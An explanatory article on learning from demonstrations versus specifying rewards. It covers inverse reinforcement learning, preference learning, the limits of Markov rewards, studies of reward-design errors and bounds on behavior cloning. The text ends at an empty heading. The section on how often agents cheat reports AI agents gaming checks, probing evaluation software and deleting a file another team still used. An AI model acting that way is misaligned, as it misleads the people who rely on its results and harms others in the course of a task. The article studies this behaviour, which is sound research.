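# When Demonstrating a Behavior Is Easier Than Writing Down or Learning Its Reward

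## Policies, rewards and the claim that a reward best defines a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program, or a robot that a program controls) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and a person normally writes the rule that produces it. This rule is easy to write for some tasks, but people can do other tasks well without being able to write one. It may then make more sense to show the agent what to do.

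The reward for merging onto a congested freeway is hard to write down. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) consider a simple one. Near the junction, an action earns +1 if it reduces the difference in speed between a car already in the lane and one coming up the ramp, and −1 if it increases the difference. This rewards matching the speed of traffic, but not keeping a safe distance from the car in front or avoiding cutting off the car behind. A designer can add a term for each, but then has to decide how to weight the terms, usually by trial and error.

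Drivers do not know these weights, or at least cannot report them. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) write that they drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward for "driving well". They add that the reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as just the driver's personal happiness. Happiness is hard to write as a function of positions and speeds, however. People teach a young adult to drive by driving while the learner watches, without specifying a reward.

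### States, actions, policies and rewards

A state describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of what comes next. In the merge, it might be the positions and speeds of the nearby cars. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as braking or accelerating. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. A reward function gives a number to what the agent does. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps in one run of the task, so a ten-second merge with ten decisions a second has H = 100. A demonstration is a record of the states someone met and the actions they took while doing the task.

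The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R(s, a), and a horizon H. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on, and the value of the policy is its expected total reward:

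J(π) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], with t running from 1 to H.

Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy that makes the expected total reward J as large as possible. Instead of ending each run after H steps, many authors, including Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, often let the run go on forever and shrink later rewards, multiplying the reward at each step by one more factor of γ than the last, where γ is a little below 1. This limits how far ahead the agent looks, much as H does. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, since 1/(1 − γ) = 100. In imitation learning, the agent gets a set of trajectories from an expert and no reward function R.

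R and P together determine which policies are best. Finding one then takes only computation, though possibly a lot of it. A policy, unlike R, already reflects P. For example, a driver's habit of braking at a certain point on the ramp depends on both what the driver wants and how the car brakes, and the two can't be separated by looking at the habit alone.

### Ng and Russell's presupposition

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to infer a reward from observed behavior. They wrote that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the ...". Abbeel and Ng repeated the claim in 2004 and extended it to say that the reward is also a better definition than the value function (the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onward).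 *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) takes the idea literally and defines a task as a particular reward function in a given MDP. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, quote Ng and Russell's sentence as a reason to learn a reward. McGill University's lecture slides on inverse reinforcement learning (2024) also include the presupposition, but without the word "robust".

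"Presupposition" seems the right word for the claim that a reward best defines a task, because the sentence reports an assumption of the field without offering proof. The claim also differs from the reward hypothesis, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states as the view that all goals can be thought of as maximizing a reward signal. A goal might be expressible as a reward and still be easier to convey or learn in some other form.

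The three adjectives make separate claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

"Succinct" here means that the reward is shorter than the policy. In Abbeel and Ng's test world, a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the agent tries to move in one of four directions. A policy written out in full lists a direction for each of the 16,384 cells, while the reward needs only one weight for each of 64 blocks of cells, and about nine in ten of those weights are zero. Abbeel and Ng built this world from a short reward, so one was bound to exist, but there is no such guarantee for tasks like merging on a freeway. They do cite some suggestive cases from nature, such as the finding that a single principle of smooth motion (minimum jerk) accounts for much of how primates move their limbs. However, the list of weights is short only because someone has already chosen the features to be weighted, and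 the agent still has to work out the policy from it.

"Robust" means that the reward still picks out the right behavior after something has gone wrong. Swamy and colleagues describe a small world with three rows, in which the goal is to stay in the top two and the expert always keeps to the middle. The expert's actions amount to "go straight". If the agent slips into the bottom row, the recordings contain no example of what to do there, but the reward is still low in that row and high in the row above. Swamy and colleagues give a somewhat different reason for expecting robustness. Methods that recover a reward let the learner act in the environment during training, so it meets the consequences of its own mistakes before anyone relies on it. This benefit comes from practice rather than from having a reward, so an experiment in which inverse reinforcement learning is more robust than copying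 could be measuring the effect of either one.

A reward is "transferable" if it yields the right new behavior when the environment changes. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a robot that must cross a city quickly and has an expert's routes to learn from. Copying the expert teaches it to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited, but a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs applies all over the city. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, argue that even a small change in how noisy the environment is can make a policy unusable while the reward stays the same. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grants only that a reward can transfer to unseen dynamics "in principle". This caution is reasonable because the argument is about the true reward, while a machine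 learns only an estimate from recordings, and that estimate may reflect peculiarities of the place where the expert made them.

### Three routes from a person to a policy

The most direct way to get a policy from demonstrations is to copy them, which is called behavior cloning. Someone records many merges, splits the recordings into pairs of state and action, and trains a model to predict the action from the state, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label from a photograph. The trained model is the policy. Nobody has to specify a reward, and the agent doesn't have to drive during training. Developers of language models call the same method supervised fine-tuning, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the demonstrations are example answers.

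Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the same recordings but learns a reward from them before training a policy. In Arora and Doshi's definition, the learner is given an MDP without its reward function and a set of the expert's trajectories, and must find the reward function that best explains them. Roughly, a reward explains the recordings if the expert's way of driving would score well under it and other ways would score worse. The agent then trains a policy on that reward by practicing in the real environment or in a model of it. Arora and Doshi cite helicopter flight as an early and well-known application. Researchers learned an expert operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights and used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter. Economists and cognitive scientists often want the reward for its own sake, but in machine learning it is mostly used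 to get a policy, and the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) accordingly counts inverse reinforcement learning as a branch of imitation learning.

A person can also leave the performing to the machine and judge what it does. The judgment may be a score, a ranking or a choice. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), for instance, a robot shows several trajectories and the person picks the one that suits them best. Researchers then fit a reward model to many such judgments and train a policy on it. With language models this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To fit the model they need an assumption about how choices depend on the reward, and a common one for a choice between trajectories τ₁ and τ₂ is:

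P(person picks τ₁) = exp(β r(τ₁)) / [ exp(β r(τ₁)) + exp(β r(τ₂)) ]

Here r(τ) is the reward of the whole trajectory, and β measures how reliably the person picks the trajectory with the higher reward. With β = 1, the person picks it 73% of the time when its reward is one point higher and 95% of the time when it is three points higher. With β = 0, the person chooses at random. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded choices most probable.

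*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats a demonstration as a choice of one trajectory from all possible trajectories, and a comparison as a choice of one from two, so that both are evidence about a single reward. This framing helps explain why one demonstration can carry much more information than one comparison. But it assumes that the demonstrator can choose any trajectory, and a poor driver, for example, can't merge perfectly.

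### Three comparisons

Arguments about whether rewards or demonstrations are better tend to run together several questions, which need separate answers.

One question, which doesn't involve learning from data, is whether it is easier for a person to write a reward or to show the behavior. In the merge example, showing the behavior is easier. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, makes the same point by asking what anyone is optimizing when they ride a bicycle. Parr also says demonstration makes less obvious sense in finance, because the costs and rewards there are grounded in real things. There is also a general argument for writing rewards. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that reinforcement learning relies much less on expert knowledge than supervised learning, which requires someone to supply the correct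 output for every data point. For example, someone who plays chess badly can still write a rule that gives +1 for checkmate.

Whether a machine should learn a reward or a policy is a separate question, and a fair comparison gives both methods the same data. Suppose a thousand merges have already been recorded. The demonstrator's work is done, and the remaining questions are statistical and computational: how many recordings each method needs, how much practice it needs, and how well the result holds up on another freeway. Ng and Russell's presupposition bears most directly on this comparison. But a reward that is shorter than the policy isn't necessarily easier to learn, because a short rule can be hard to find.

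Judging a behavior can be easier or harder than demonstrating it, even for the same person. A passenger who has never held a license can tell a smooth merge from a frightening one, but finding a subtle fault in a long computer program may take more skill than writing a correct program. Researchers call this difference in difficulty between producing a good answer and recognizing one the generation-verification gap. The two methods also differ in how much information they provide. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan and colleagues (2019) note that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, while a preference is a single binary answer, which provides very little information for learning a complicated function. They propose using both, with demonstrations narrowing down the possible rewards before the person is asked for preferences.

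Abbeel and Ng hold that driving is easier to demonstrate than to write a reward for, and that the machine should use the demonstration to learn a reward. These views are consistent, but the second does not follow from the first. If the only problem were that rewards are hard to write, behavior cloning would solve it too, because it doesn't require the designer to write one. Abbeel and Ng justify the step to learning a reward by citing the presupposition that a reward best defines a task. Similarly, if people turn out to be better at judging behavior than demonstrating it, that would not establish whether the reward is simpler for a machine to learn than the policy.

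## Why writing down a reward goes wrong, and when it does not

A task may have no reward function that fits it, or one may exist but the designer may write one that doesn't fit. Proofs can settle whether a fitting reward exists. Researchers have had to watch people write rewards, and read the ones they publish, to find out whether people write one that fits.

### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers assume that a fitting reward always exists, an idea called the reward hypothesis. Its usual wording comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning: "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

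In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, hypothesize more boldly that intelligence itself, including knowledge, learning and perception, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Roughly, an agent that has to collect a lot of reward in a complicated world will need to see, remember and plan, and so will come to do these things. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* disputes that one number is sufficient and favors a separate reward for each objective. Even if Silver and colleagues are right about which abilities a reward can produce, their hypothesis doesn't help anyone write the reward for merging onto a freeway.

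### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the reward hypothesis mathematically. A Markov reward, such as the R(s, a) of a standard MDP, depends only on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state). Abel and colleagues considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories. They proved that each kind includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

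One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. Suppose an agent walks through room 1 and then room 2, and presses a left or a right button in each. The task is to press a different button in each room, so the policies LR and RL are acceptable, while LL and RR are not. The totals are:

J(LR) = R(1, L) + R(2, R)

J(RL) = R(1, R) + R(2, L)

J(LL) = R(1, L) + R(2, L)

J(RR) = R(1, R) + R(2, R)

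The same four rewards appear in the top two lines as in the bottom two, so J(LR) + J(RL) = J(LL) + J(RR). If LR and RL each earn 10, then LL and RR earn 20 between them, and at least one of them earns 10 or more. No choice of R puts both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues also give a more natural case, in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

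This is easy to fix by including in the room 2 state which button the agent pressed in room 1. A reward of 1 for pressing the other button then produces the right behavior. So the impossibility depends on how the designer describes the states. But an agent with four possible moves at each step has about a trillion possible histories after 20 steps, which makes a reward that depends on the whole history hard to learn.

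Such tasks aren't rare among randomly chosen ones. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random, 200 for each setting, in worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no fitting reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often the problem comes up in practice.

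Another of their theorems shows that rewards are not always "transferable", as Ng and Russell called them. A task can have a fitting reward in each of several environments without any single reward that fits it in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know which environments the agent will work in before writing the reward.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions under which the hypothesis does hold. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them. Four of the conditions are the standard ones for expected utility:

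- The preferences compare every pair of options.
- They contain no cycles.
- No outcome is so bad that even the smallest chance of it is unacceptable.
- Mixing the same extra possibility into two options doesn't change which is better.

The remaining condition, on time, is roughly that the ranking of ways a run might continue can't depend on what has already happened. The two-button task satisfies the four standard conditions, since one could assign 1 to the histories LR and RL and 0 to the others. But it breaks the condition on time, because pressing left in room 2 is right only if the agent pressed right in room 1.

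Some ordinary-sounding goals break one of the conditions. If a railway refuses to accept any added risk of injury, however small, to gain speed, its goal breaks the third condition. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines the practical consequences for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does (always being able to turn back, for example).

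Merging onto a freeway probably has a fitting reward, provided the state includes the last few seconds of traffic. Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds a fitting reward whenever one exists. However, the algorithm takes the environment and a list of acceptable policies as input, so it only helps a designer who can already say which behavior is right.

### What people write

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent that spends 200 steps on a grid of 4 by 4 or 6 by 6 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to be hungry for as few steps as possible. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose four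 reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus.

A correct reward follows directly from the goal. It gives 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added something, usually to steer the agent toward water, and 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. Booth and colleagues counted a reward as failing if, for at least one placement of the food and water, the best policy under it performed worse than the best policy under the correct reward. 83% of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighboring corners, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

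One participant submitted this reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, so the agent never eats, even though each number is reasonable for the situation it scores. An agent that stays beside the water collects 0.3 on every step when it is hungry and not thirsty. To earn more, it has to walk to the food, which can take nine steps on the smaller grid, and after nine steps it would still be free of thirst only 39% of the time (0.9⁹).

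Booth and colleagues trace most of the failures to this habit of scoring situations one at a time, which 83% of participants described. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over a run. In effect, participants judged single moments, and the algorithm added up those judgments.

Participants also tended to fit the reward to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm. One discarded reward scored 138,092 over training with such an algorithm, and its replacement scored 1,031.

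Most of the participants were students, and the study covered a single toy problem, so 53% is not an error rate for the profession. Still, the description of a real-world task rarely includes a correct reward. The participants worked by trial and error, which is typical. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners by Booth and colleagues, 92% had designed their latest reward that way.

Published rewards have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most of them from leading conferences and journals. In 13 of the 19, the reward included shaping, which is extra reward for behavior that usually leads to a good result. The designers rewarded staying near the center of the lane, passing other vehicles, or steering straight at all times, and one penalized changing lanes.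 These rules of thumb are sometimes wrong. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward function. One tests whether the reward ranks two drives the same way people do, when people agree on which is better. Another calculates how much risk is acceptable under the reward. For example, a reward of +1 for arriving, −1 for crashing and 0 for staying parked favors any trip with less than a 50% chance of a crash. Most of the published rewards, and often all of them, failed the tests for these two checks and for the check on shaping. These rewards could give a higher total to driving that people agree is worse.

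The 2021 paper attributes the difficulty as much to driving itself as to the designers. A drive affects passengers, pedestrians, other drivers, regulators and the climate, and someone has to put all these effects on one scale. Knox and colleagues also found no established way to measure how well a reward reflects what these people want.

### Building a house in Minecraft

The organizers of the MineRL BASALT competitions, held in the video game Minecraft in 2021 and 2022, sought tasks of this kind, including finding a cave, making a waterfall and building a house in the style of a nearby village. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021), the original proposal, contrasts them with the tasks of an older contest, MineRL Diamond, which came with reward functions. BASALT's tasks deliberately had none. A program can count the blocks in a house, but a program that judges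 whether the house suits the village is much harder to write. Teams received a description in words and could use demonstrations, comparisons or any other feedback from people who knew the game. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023) describes the second year, when human judges assessed the results and the organizers turned their verdicts into a ranking with TrueSkill, a rating system for game players.

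*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the three winning teams used very different methods and performed about equally well overall. The top team used behavior cloning to move around and hand-written routines for jobs like building, while another winner used a method related to inverse reinforcement learning. Human players remained clearly better than the programs in both years, but that gap doesn't mean much now because the models are several years old. The top team's method is more interesting, because its members could write down part of the policy for a task whose reward nobody had written.

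The BASALT competitions also produced *BEDD* (2023), a dataset that contains nearly 14,000 videos of people doing the tasks and more than 3,000 comparisons by human judges.

### When a program can check the answer

For some tasks, the reward is short. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof, so the designer only needs to write a reward of 1 for acceptance. Games have rules that determine who won. For a programming task, the designer can run the code against unit tests, small programs that compare its output with the right answer.

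Demonstrations are harder to get than rewards here. Nobody can demonstrate a proof of an open problem, and human games can't show better play than that of the best humans. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model, R1-Zero, mainly by rewarding correct final answers to math problems and code that passed tests, without first training it on example solutions. Behavior cloning alone offers no comparable way to surpass the demonstrator.

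However, a reward that is short to write down can still be hard to learn from. If an agent almost never succeeds by chance, its reward is almost always zero. This is why designers resort to shaping, and partly why demonstrations are appealing even when a reward is available. MineRL Diamond supplied both a reward and demonstrations, and many of its participants used imitation learning.

A check also has to match the goal, and how closely it does varies a lot. In chess the match is exact, because checkmate is the goal. A proof checker establishes that a proof is valid, though someone could have stated the wrong theorem. Unit tests only try certain inputs. If the tests for a sorting program use three lists, a program that stores the three sorted lists will pass without sorting anything. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies the check but not the intent behind it.

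### How often agents cheat

Several groups measured reward hacking in 2026. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. It gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough. For example, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But this uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the lowest and highest rates.

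Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a test. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It did free up space, but it violated a condition that a human colleague would have taken for granted, like the safe following distance missing from the simple reward for merging.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers tasks with an exceptionally clear test of success. The agent has to find a secret string of characters by breaking into a simulated computer system, within set rules. Every model AISI tested sometimes tried to break the rules, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or probing the evaluation software. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude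 Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, and AISI reviews runs by hand to keep successful cheats out of its published scores. It found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and suggests that the details of training matter more.

Counting cheats itself requires judgment. AISI used a language model to flag them and warns that the model may have missed some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting known loopholes in a set of coding and command-line tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The method is reliable for those loopholes but provides less evidence about ones that nobody thought to plant.

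These figures show that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the model, but they describe finished models at work. They don't show how often training on a check goes wrong, or whether it teaches models to please their grader more generally. Cheating also depends on the circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

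## Copying actions: how much demonstration data behavior cloning needs

Behavior cloning uses no reward, so the agent has none to exploit. Its weakness is that a copied policy makes mistakes, and the demonstrations may not show what to do after one. In some settings, the number of demonstrations needed therefore grows with the square of the task's length. Researchers long believed this was true in general, but it isn't true in the most common setting. For robots, the number can grow much faster than the square.

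### The algorithm and its loss

With n demonstrations of H steps each, behavior cloning learns from nH state-action pairs. The developer chooses a set of candidate policies, Π, such as the policies a given neural network can represent. An optimizer searches Π for the policy with the lowest loss on the pairs.

The simplest loss is the share of pairs in which the candidate picks a different action from the expert. Developers more often use the logarithmic loss, or log loss, which depends on how much probability the candidate gives to the expert's action:

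loss(π) = Σ log( 1 / π(a | s) ), summed over all nH pairs.

A candidate's loss grows by about 0.1 when it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and by 4.6 when it gives that action a probability of 0.01. The candidate with the lowest log loss makes the recordings most probable. Language models use the same loss to learn to predict text.

A low loss on the recordings isn't the goal, however. The goal is low regret, the gap in expected total reward between the expert and the learner when each acts alone:

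regret = J(expert) − J(learner)

The learner never sees this reward, but theorists assume that one exists and work out how large the gap could be. This depends on log|Π|, the logarithm of the number of candidates, because more candidates take more data to tell apart. With log|Π| = 10 there are about 22,000 candidates. For Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells and four directions, log|Π| is about 22,700 if every possible policy is a candidate. A neural network has infinitely many settings, so theorists replace log|Π| with other measures of complexity, but the reasoning is similar. Most of the results also assume that the expert's policy is among the candidates.

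### Why one slip can be expensive

Suppose the learner picks a wrong action with probability ε per step, measured on the states that the expert visits. Each step earns between 0 and 1. The chance that the first slip happens at step t is at most ε. In the merge, the slip might leave the car half out of its lane, a position that no recording contains, and in the worst case the learner then earns nothing for the rest of the run. A slip at the first step costs up to H points, a slip at the second up to H − 1, and so on:

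regret ≤ ε [ H + (H − 1) + … + 1 ] = ε H(H + 1) / 2

With H = 100 and an error rate of 1%, the regret could be 50.5 points out of 100. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would be only 1 point. This growth in regret is called compounding error. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published the classic analysis in 2010, with a three-state example in which regret does grow with the square of H.

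The remaining step is to relate ε to the number of demonstrations, n. Longer demonstrations contain more pairs but may not reduce ε, because the pairs within a run depend on one another. A hundred frames of the same gap in traffic may add little information beyond the first. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that ε can be of order log|Π|/n however long the runs are, even with only two candidates. Combining the two steps gives a regret of order H² log|Π|/n.

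### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, fills the gap in the recordings by letting the learner make mistakes during training. The developer trains a policy on the demonstrations and runs it. The expert then labels each state the policy reached with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labeled states to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. If the learner drifts toward the barrier, the data soon includes the expert's actions for steering back.

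This advice only helps if steering back is possible. The recoverability parameter, μ, measures how much one wrong action can cost when the expert takes over immediately afterward:

μ = the largest value of Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a), over all states, actions and steps.

Here Q(s, a) is the expected reward from that step on if the agent takes action a in state s and the expert chooses every later action. The agent might lose 1 point for a small drift that the expert can correct. If the wrong action sends the car off a bridge, the agent can lose all the remaining points, so μ can be as large as H. DAgger's regret is of order μH log|Π|/n, which is linear in H when mistakes are easy to correct. When μ is close to H, the regret is quadratic in H, which is no better than the old bound for cloning.

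DAgger also needs an expert who stays available throughout training, and it requires letting a partly trained policy act, which is hard to justify on a real freeway.

### The revised bound

Foster and colleagues found that much of the apparent gap between cloning and DAgger came from how theorists had analyzed cloning. Their argument compares whole runs instead of single steps. Suppose the expert is deterministic, and let p be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. A run without any disagreement earns the same reward as the expert's, and any other run loses at most R, the largest total reward available, so the regret is at most R × p.

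The expert and the learner pass through the same states until they first disagree, so a first disagreement is equally likely whichever of them is in control. The expert's recordings are therefore enough to estimate p, and the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake don't affect the estimate.

A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a share p of runs matches all n demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). Among |Π| candidates, probably none with p well above log|Π|/n will match them all, so the regret is of order R log|Π|/n.

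This version of the argument requires deterministic candidates and a perfect fit to the recordings. Foster and colleagues prove the same rate for cloning with log loss, which also allows candidates that act at random. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

When every step can earn up to 1 point, R equals the horizon H, and the regret grows in proportion to H instead of H². When only the outcome earns reward, such as 1 point for a completed merge, R is 1 and the regret does not depend on H.

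The old bound was too high because it combined two worst cases that don't occur together for a learner that fits its data perfectly. The error rate ε is largest when the errors are concentrated in a few runs, but a given ε does the most damage when the errors are spread out, one to a run.

An imperfect fit adds less regret when it is measured by log loss than by counting errors. If training ends with a log loss per demonstration that is ε above the best possible, this adds only about Rε to the regret, while an excess of ε in the share of wrong actions can add RHε. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of log loss, because log loss adds up over the steps of a run while the share of wrong actions is an average. If a network keeps making errors at a fixed rate per step, however much data it gets, its excess log loss grows with H, and the regret can again grow with the square of H.

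### A worked example

Take a merge with H = 100 steps, each worth up to 1 point, and log|Π| = 10. The target is a regret of 1 point. Leaving out constants, the old bound gives

100² × 10 / n = 1, so n = 100,000 demonstrations,

and the new one gives

100 × 10 / n = 1, so n = 1,000 demonstrations.

At ten seconds per merge, that is the difference between 278 hours of driving and less than three. Including the constants and requiring 95% confidence raises the second figure to about 11,000 merges. Both figures are guaranteed to be enough for every problem of this size, so a particular task may need far fewer demonstrations.

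One condition for this saving is that the policy shares parameters across steps, meaning that one network chooses the action at every step. Nearly all practical systems work this way. If each step has its own rule instead, the learner has 100 rules to learn. With log|Π| = 10 for each rule, the total is 1,000, and cloning again needs 100,000 demonstrations. DAgger does help in this case and needs about 1,000 if μ = 1.

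The expert also has to be deterministic, and people rarely are. The same driver may brake in one merge and accelerate in the next, in identical traffic. Copying an expert who acts partly at random leads in the worst case to a regret of order H √(log|Π|/n), which again means 100,000 demonstrations in the example. Halving the regret then takes four times as many demonstrations, and Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this quadratic growth, even one that queries the expert. But if no single action changes the expected total by more than about 1 point in either direction, roughly 1,000 demonstrations are enough.

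| Setting (H = 100, target regret 1) | Demonstrations, constants dropped |
|---|---|
| Cloning, old bound | 100,000 |
| DAgger, shared parameters, μ = 1 | 1,000 |
| Cloning with log loss, deterministic expert, shared parameters | 1,000 |
| Same, but a separate rule for each step | 100,000 |
| Same, but a random expert (worst case) | 100,000 |
| Same, but a random expert and cheap mistakes | 1,000 |

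With shared parameters and a deterministic expert, DAgger has no general advantage over cloning in how regret depends on the horizon. Foster and colleagues show that every method, with or without access to the expert, has regret of order H/n on some problem with just two candidates and μ = 1. They still expect access to the expert to help in practice, for other reasons. In one of their constructions, the expert's first move follows a very complicated pattern, but the second move can easily repair any error in the first. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the repair.

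### Experiments with longer and longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the new bound by training neural networks to copy other neural networks in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure walks, and in the Atari shooting game BeamRider. They varied H from 50 to 500 steps and rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was always 1. The bound then predicts that regret won't grow with H. For a given number of demonstrations, regret stayed about the same in Walker2d as H increased and fell slightly in BeamRider. Foster and colleagues suggest that longer runs help because they contain more pairs to learn from.

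In the language experiment, regret did rise with H, although the paper's introduction describes performance as largely independent of H. A small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, had to complete strings of brackets by closing every open one in the right order. It scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Regret rose mildly with H in a fourth task, steering a car around obstacles.

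Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the difficulty of the task. Closing a longer string of brackets takes a more complex policy, so the effective log|Π| grows with H. They checked this by measuring the size of the weights in the expert networks, a rough indicator of complexity. The weights grew considerably with H for the brackets and much less for the car. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the bound less reassuring for language, where longer answers are often harder too.

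Each learner in the experiments also had the same architecture as the expert it copied, so it could represent the expert's policy exactly. Cloning lacks this advantage when the demonstrators are human.

### When actions are continuous

A steering angle can take any value in a range, so a copied angle is almost never exactly right. The argument about whole runs then fails, because the probability of at least one disagreement is always close to 1. Performance depends instead on whether small errors die out or grow.

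*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a cloned policy's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H, even in systems that seem safe. In these systems, the effect of a small push shrinks exponentially over time, both with no control and under the expert's control, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. Yet in some of them, any smooth, deterministic learner makes exponentially larger errors when it controls the system than it makes on the expert's recordings. As an illustration, an error that grew by 10% per step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

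The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is controlling. Each expert's corrections keep that expert's system stable but would destabilize the other, so whichever corrections the learner copies will amplify its errors in one of the two. Making no corrections would be safe in both systems, but it would imitate the experts poorly.

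Since the problem lies in the recordings and the form of the policy, a different learning algorithm doesn't solve it. The theorem also covers inverse reinforcement learning, unless the learner can practice in the environment. The result is stronger if the system is unstable when nobody steers it. On some problems of this kind, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth.

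Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated one of their difficult systems. Sending no control signal, or a random one, produced larger errors at first than the learned policies did. But those errors didn't accumulate, and in the end both did better than every learned policy.

These are worst cases, and exponential growth isn't inevitable with continuous actions, as Walker2d shows. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning works when the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible states. Their negative result for stable systems doesn't apply to some more complicated policies, such as those that commit to several actions at once and diffusion policies, which generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it.

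### Acting in chunks and adding noise

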